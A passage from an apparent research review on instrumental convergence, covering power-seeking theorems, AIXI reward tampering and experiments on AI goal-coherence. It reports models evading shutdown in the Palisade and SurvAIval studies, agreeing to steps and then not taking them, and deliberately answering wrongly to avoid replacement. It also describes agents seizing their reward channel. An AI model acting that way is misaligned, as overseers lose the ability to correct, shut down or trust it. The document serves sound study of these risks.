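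Another bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees four prizes on successive days and may take only one. If its desires are random, it will prefer to take the first prize a quarter of the time and to wait three-quarters of the time, the same odds as at the fork. The last bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and choose freely between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires allows two possible results, and changing them allows one. If the values of these three results are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

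None of these is a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and it faces the choice again after each round it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan will probably play. As with the coloured lamps, the result depends on which outcomes count as different. If the agent could care only about whether it ended up alive, half of all random desires would favour leaving at once. Gallow prefers the finer description of outcomes because a real agent might care about how it spends its time as well as where it ends up.

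Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of convergence. The paper measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that a second position does, plus others, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra distributions extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this pattern, provided a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since the agent can always ignore it.

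Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so the resulting positions often can't be ranked by power alone. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one and face equal odds of the other three. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others.

| Agent's goals | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
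|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, and one that is hard to please chooses B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals. He expects convergence to be more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would find such a chance attractive, unless it had to give up a lot to take it or its prospects were already very good. Convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky.

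Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on counting goals. Suppose an agent's goal is worth 100 to it if nobody interferes and 20 if someone revokes the goal partway through. If the chance of revocation is 10%, the agent expects 92, so removing that chance is worth up to 8. The same holds for any goal that takes time to achieve and that interference would set back. But the argument applies only if the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. An agent that thinks people might know better can prefer to let them intervene. And Clark concedes that even where the incentive exists, it may be too small to determine what the agent does.

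How much this matters in practice depends on the goals that training produces. Thorstad accepts that training can instil the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys. He doubts that such errors will grow into indifference to human disempowerment, because language models understand morality well. When asked how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is good evidence of understanding, but a system can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it, as Dung argued about superintelligence and ethics.

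### AIXI on death and reward

Whether even AIXI, whose goal is completely specified, tries to survive depends on a detail of how its rewards are written. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability AIXI's hypotheses give to the sequence of observations and rewards ending as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. The paper proves that, for a reward-maximising agent, such an ending has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

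Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.6 each round by staying alive, and death gives 0. The agent stays alive. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive gives −0.4 a round and death still gives 0, so the agent takes the first opportunity to die. Subtracting a constant from the rewards would not normally change an agent's behaviour, but it does here because the value of death stays fixed at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its environment from the start, avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, and seeks death if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, although a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

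Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards from 0 to 1, so death is never better than continuing. But the measure also caps total reward at 1, so an agent that has already collected all of it gains nothing by surviving. An agent may also prefer a short life with more reward to a long one with less. For example, an action that earns 0.9 and leads to death in the next round beats a safe life that earns 0.5 in total.

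AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it only observes histories in which it survives. Suppose it compares a hypothesis with a 10% risk of death each round to an otherwise identical one with no risk. After it survives 20 rounds, the dangerous hypothesis has 12% of its original weight relative to the safe one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it takes shrinks towards zero, whatever the true danger. As AIXI survives more real risks, it would therefore give up less reward to avoid them. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

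An agent that seeks reward may also tamper with the reward itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" for rewriting their own inputs. They also made each agent's code part of the environment, where it could be damaged, whereas the original AIXI stands outside its environment. A reward maximiser would use the box to show itself the highest reward, and would then care only about surviving. An agent that seeks accurate predictions would also use the box, because it can make its inputs easy to predict. Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not, since it has nothing to learn from inputs it has made up.

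*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that have no such box. Suppose a screen displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. The agent's data are equally consistent with being rewarded for how well the world is going and being rewarded for whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If that raises its reward, it has a reason to take control of the camera and keep people away from it.

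The argument assumes that the agent can think of both hypotheses, has no strong initial bias towards the intended one, and plans rationally about what to learn. Testing must also have little downside, and the agent must have actions that would let it take control and defeat people's attempts to stop it. Universal intelligence does not penalise such tampering, because it counts whatever reward the environment sends. An agent that seizes a simulated reward channel during the test therefore gets full credit for the reward it collects.

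### Which measures meet the premises

An agent with a high Υ comes closest to meeting the premises of the theorems, because it responds to reward and plans ahead in many environments. But an optimal agent in the theorems already knows the reward function, whereas an agent in Legg and Hutter's test has to discover it. Keeping options open is useful to an agent that can find out which option is best. Suppose only one of the four places at the fork gives any reward, each is equally likely to be the one, and the robot doesn't know which it is. If the robot has to settle without looking, going right succeeds a quarter of the time, no more often than going left. If it can look into all three rooms before settling, going right succeeds three-quarters of the time.

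The weights in Υ don't have to be symmetrical either. If the environment that rewards being switched off has a program three bits shorter than each of the other three, it gets eight times the weight of each. Going left then succeeds in 8/11 (73%) of cases by weight, though another reference machine could reverse this. A high Υ therefore favours survival and open options when the agent can learn what is rewarded and the reference machine doesn't give extra weight to environments that reward dead ends. Even then, this applies to behaviour over a weighted average of environments and doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in any particular one, such as the real world.

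The retargetability theorem fits Chollet's measure well, but it applies to the skill programs. A learner that reverses its email filter when the scoring function changes is, in Turner and Tadepalli's terms, a retargetable training process, and any tendency to seek power belongs to the programs it produces. Whether such a tendency appears depends on the task. An email filter's choices don't affect which messages come next, so it has no options to preserve. Turner and Tadepalli consider their results less worrying in this kind of case, because the system is retargetable over actions and not over final outcomes.

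In WarCraft III, by contrast, a player who loses every base can do very little afterwards. If the evaluator scored final positions in many different ways, most of the scoring functions would favour programs that survive and gather resources. This incentive wouldn't extend beyond the game, because the learner starts each task afresh and the state it reaches in one task doesn't affect its options in the next. But a lifelong learner that uses its computing time badly in one task can have fewer options in later ones, so the theorem could apply across tasks, provided the learner has aims that extend across them.

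The theorems don't apply to a predictor that works from a fixed record, because its forecasts don't change what comes next. In Tarsney's terms, no forecast gives it more power than another.

This changes when people act on the forecasts, as in the bank run example. But counting goals still reveals little, because a theorem about most goals can't establish which behaviour serves a particular goal, in this case accuracy. A system that chose its forecasts to be accurate over many years would have a reason to keep running and to make the world more predictable, much like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent with its box. A system that only minimises the penalty on its next forecast has no reason to keep running, though it may still prefer a forecast that makes itself true.

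The measures based on description length are defined in terms of goals, so a system that scores high meets the premise that it acts as if it had a goal. Convergence nearly follows from the definition of Xu and Rivera's ratio, which uses random reward functions. The ratio favoured policies that passed through states with many exits, as Turner and colleagues' theorem would suggest. But the goal of a system trained for one purpose is not chosen at random.

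Kosoy's measure scores a policy by whichever goal gives it the highest score, and it excludes some of the goals that make dying worthwhile. An agent that wants only to switch itself off as soon as possible scores low if a short, fast program can do so equally well. Many of the remaining, harder goals would take time and resources, but difficulty alone doesn't make lasting power useful. The chess program that switches itself off after one game can still score high if it plays so well that no short, fast program can match it.

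## Whether more capable AI systems behave more coherently

The theorems about power-seeking apply to systems that already pursue some goal. Only experiments can show whether AI models become more like such systems as they become more capable. Researchers have looked at how fully a model uses its abilities, whether its choices fit a single ranking, whether its mistakes are consistent, and whether it resists being switched off. The results so far are mixed, partly because the experiments measure different properties.

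### Effort compared with ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't separate these cases because it scores only what a system does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore tested each model's abilities one at a time, then compared its performance on a larger task with what those abilities should allow. Their score is

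GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R* is the predicted performance if the model made full use of its abilities. A model that does so scores 1, even if it fails to solve the task perfectly.

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simple simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. To find R*, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated which blocks it would choose with errors of that size.

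Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that it should reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A second model that builds the same towers, but measures too poorly to do better than 16 cm, would score 1.

In a second task, the model is given the heights and must work out how to make two towers as equal in height as possible, without measuring anything. In a third, it must also build the towers, while the software replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting Wikipedia passage. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

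Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but then took only one.

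The models ranked in a similar order across the four tasks, but this ranking was only weakly related to how well they performed. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers from a given plan, but did no better than the others when they also had to make the plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its predicted best.

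This is good evidence that a model can have an ability without fully using it, at least in models that are now far behind the best. This conclusion depends on small tasks demanding less motivation than large ones, and on the model knowing how to combine the parts. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and taking only one reading would serve that aim instead. A model that fully pursued whatever goal it was given would score 1 even if it had no goal of its own.

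### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. A model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

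P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The utility function fitted choices better in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles were also rarer in these models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The function does more than restate behaviour, because it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. It uses only two numbers per outcome, while 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs.

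Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations roughly as means to an end. They described situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70% chance of the good one should be worth 7. Larger models' preferences came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

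Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the basic fit in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But when they tried to use those preferences to motivate the models to work harder, they found no reliable effect. This gives us reason to doubt that the preferences reflect the models' goals, just as we would doubt that money was a person's goal if he said he loved it but wouldn't do any extra work for it.

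### What happens when the questions change

Forcing models to choose may create some of the order in their preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends. Depending on the model, they gave one of these answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about stated preferences. Such answers may reflect indifference or the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, and a model that must say "A" or "B" can't express either. The experiments by Mazeika and colleagues therefore can't establish that a model's preferences are complete in Thornley's sense.

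Wording and order matter too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to a survey of cultural values shifted greatly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the response format. To account for order, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always says "A" then looks indifferent, so if larger models do this less, they will appear to have more definite preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues' results held up under translation into seven languages and changes to phrasing and labels, but argues that deployment context can reshape a model's preferences.

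In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar set a harder test. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and rewrote each as a ladder of seven versions, with every version offering more of what makes the statement attractive than the one before. If a model prefers a moderate increase in religious freedom to a new public park, it should also prefer a large increase to the park. The researchers compared 100 ladders with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, and counted how often a model's rate of choosing the ladder statement rose or stayed the same at every step.

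| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average pass rate over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini, and with reasoning it did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which passed 60.0%. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. They could evidently identify the better version, but their other comparisons didn't reflect this.

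The test is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail. But a model that ignored the steps and always rejected the ladder statement would pass, because its rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, which may partly explain its high score. The results are more useful as evidence that coherence doesn't simply rise with size than as a ranking of particular models.

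In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. Their results partly support Mazeika and colleagues. When the models chose between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that most strongly favoured one position on the page, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant. For a set of work tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is true, but a model can have fewer cycles because it has stopped favouring one position, without having acquired a goal.

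Some of their findings are harder to explain as obedience. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and the difference grew with capability. This looks like a preference that nobody asked for, but it may be weak, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would make any effort to satisfy it.

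Inconsistency can also be systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a model's choices by several rankings instead of one ranking plus noise. Such a model could produce cycles even though each of its rankings is transitive, like the company board whose three directors each have a consistent ranking.

### Consistent errors and random errors

If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting error into two parts:

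error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has a squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

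The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family.

| Task | What changed | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Science and general-knowledge questions | Longer reasoning | Rose |
| Fixing faults in software | More actions | Rose |
| Multiple-choice questions about AI safety | Longer reasoning | Rose |
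| Easy general-knowledge questions | Larger Qwen3 models | Fell |
| Hardest general-knowledge questions | Larger Qwen3 models | Stayed level or rose, with much noise |
| Imitating an optimiser | Larger models | Rose |
| Science questions | Averaging several o4-mini answers | Fell |

Hard questions take longer to answer, which could explain the effect of reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were more scattered but about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

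Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a bad goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that we can infer little about this from error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, with 20 from variance, and a large model has a total error of 1, with 0.9 from variance. The large model has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and the small model 0.2, yet the large model is far more reliable and its answers vary less. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence stayed level or improved as size increased.

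This criticism is largely right. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess at questions that are too hard, and the guesses will vary. These random errors show the limits of the student's knowledge and are not evidence against the wish to pass. Someone replying on behalf of the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. They said the paper measures whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts.

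The results are still useful evidence that long tasks make models less predictable, but they are weaker evidence about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect consistent error to dominate in that case, because greater capability removes the other errors and leaves the mistake in the objective. o3's growing tendency to side with its grader during training would be an error of this kind.

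### Resisting shutdown

Experiments on shutdown test for instrumental behaviour more directly. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, thirteen models worked on a list of maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

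The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves or because they took their instructions to mean they should finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter test that counted any delay as a failure. Under the original instructions, the model complied at once in 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions warned that it might have to shut down and must comply, and to all 1,000 runs when they also explained how to shut down and said that doing so took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished its work.

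The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were enough to explain why the models avoided shutdown. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs the model's reason to stay on. One reply distinguished protecting the current task from a general drive to survive, which training might instil. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the behaviour. The runs in which the model had finished its task are the most informative, because a general drive should have persisted when no maths remained. They are evidence against a strong general drive in these models but don't rule out a weak one.

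Evidence from newer models is less reassuring. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 15 models into 142 simulated jobs in which a person left the model to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. In 26.4% of 6,944 runs, the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. It often agreed to a step and then didn't take it.

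The rates don't rise consistently with capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 64%, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. These results don't prove that the most capable models have weaker goals, because their developers may have trained them harder to accept control. Some of the behaviour may also be innocent. In 43% of its cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers counted as delay.

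The paired scenarios give better evidence about motives. On a short knowledge test, models deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. But a coding agent asked to delete itself resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Models also protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as much as they protected themselves. So some models do respond to what will happen to them, but much of what looks like self-preservation protects the work or the people who depend on it.

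Other results are mixed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that models rarely broke rules to gain an instrumental advantage. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful affected their behavior more than raising the stakes or threatening the model's existence. In *SurvAIval*, by contrast, models blocked the outcome in 24% of cases when it was deletion and 12% when it was a milder restriction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies and found that their dramatic scenarios could not distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios triggered.

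### An experiment to separate learning from having goals

None of these studies isolates the effect of learning efficiency. A more capable model usually differs from a weaker one in size, data, training rewards and safety training, any of which could explain a difference in behaviour. The optimiser experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. They trained networks of different sizes on the same objective, which was to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. But size is only a rough substitute for learning efficiency, and copying an optimiser's steps is different from having the goal of reaching the lowest point.

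A better experiment would train many agents on the same games with the same reward, varying only features that affect how fast they learn, such as memory or exploration method. Researchers would measure efficiency by the number of actions each agent needs to master a new game, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Once the agents had learned to win, researchers would check separately that each one understands an instruction to lose and knows which moves lose. They would then tell the agents to lose, and score both the winning and losing efforts with Everitt and colleagues' formula. Scores of 0.9 at winning and 0.4 at losing would suggest a lasting preference for winning, while 0.9 at both would not. Offering to switch the agent off after the game would test whether it also protects that preference when it has no task to finish.

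If the gap between the two scores grew with learning speed, that would suggest that efficient learning comes with lasting goals. If the gap stayed the same, that would support Chollet's view. To find out how much the gap depends on the objective, researchers could test a second set of agents with the same range of learning speeds, but reward them for following instructions to win or lose.

Slow learners need more practice to reach the same skill, and the extra rewards might strengthen a preference for winning. The researchers would therefore have to compare the agents twice, once at equal skill and once after equal training.
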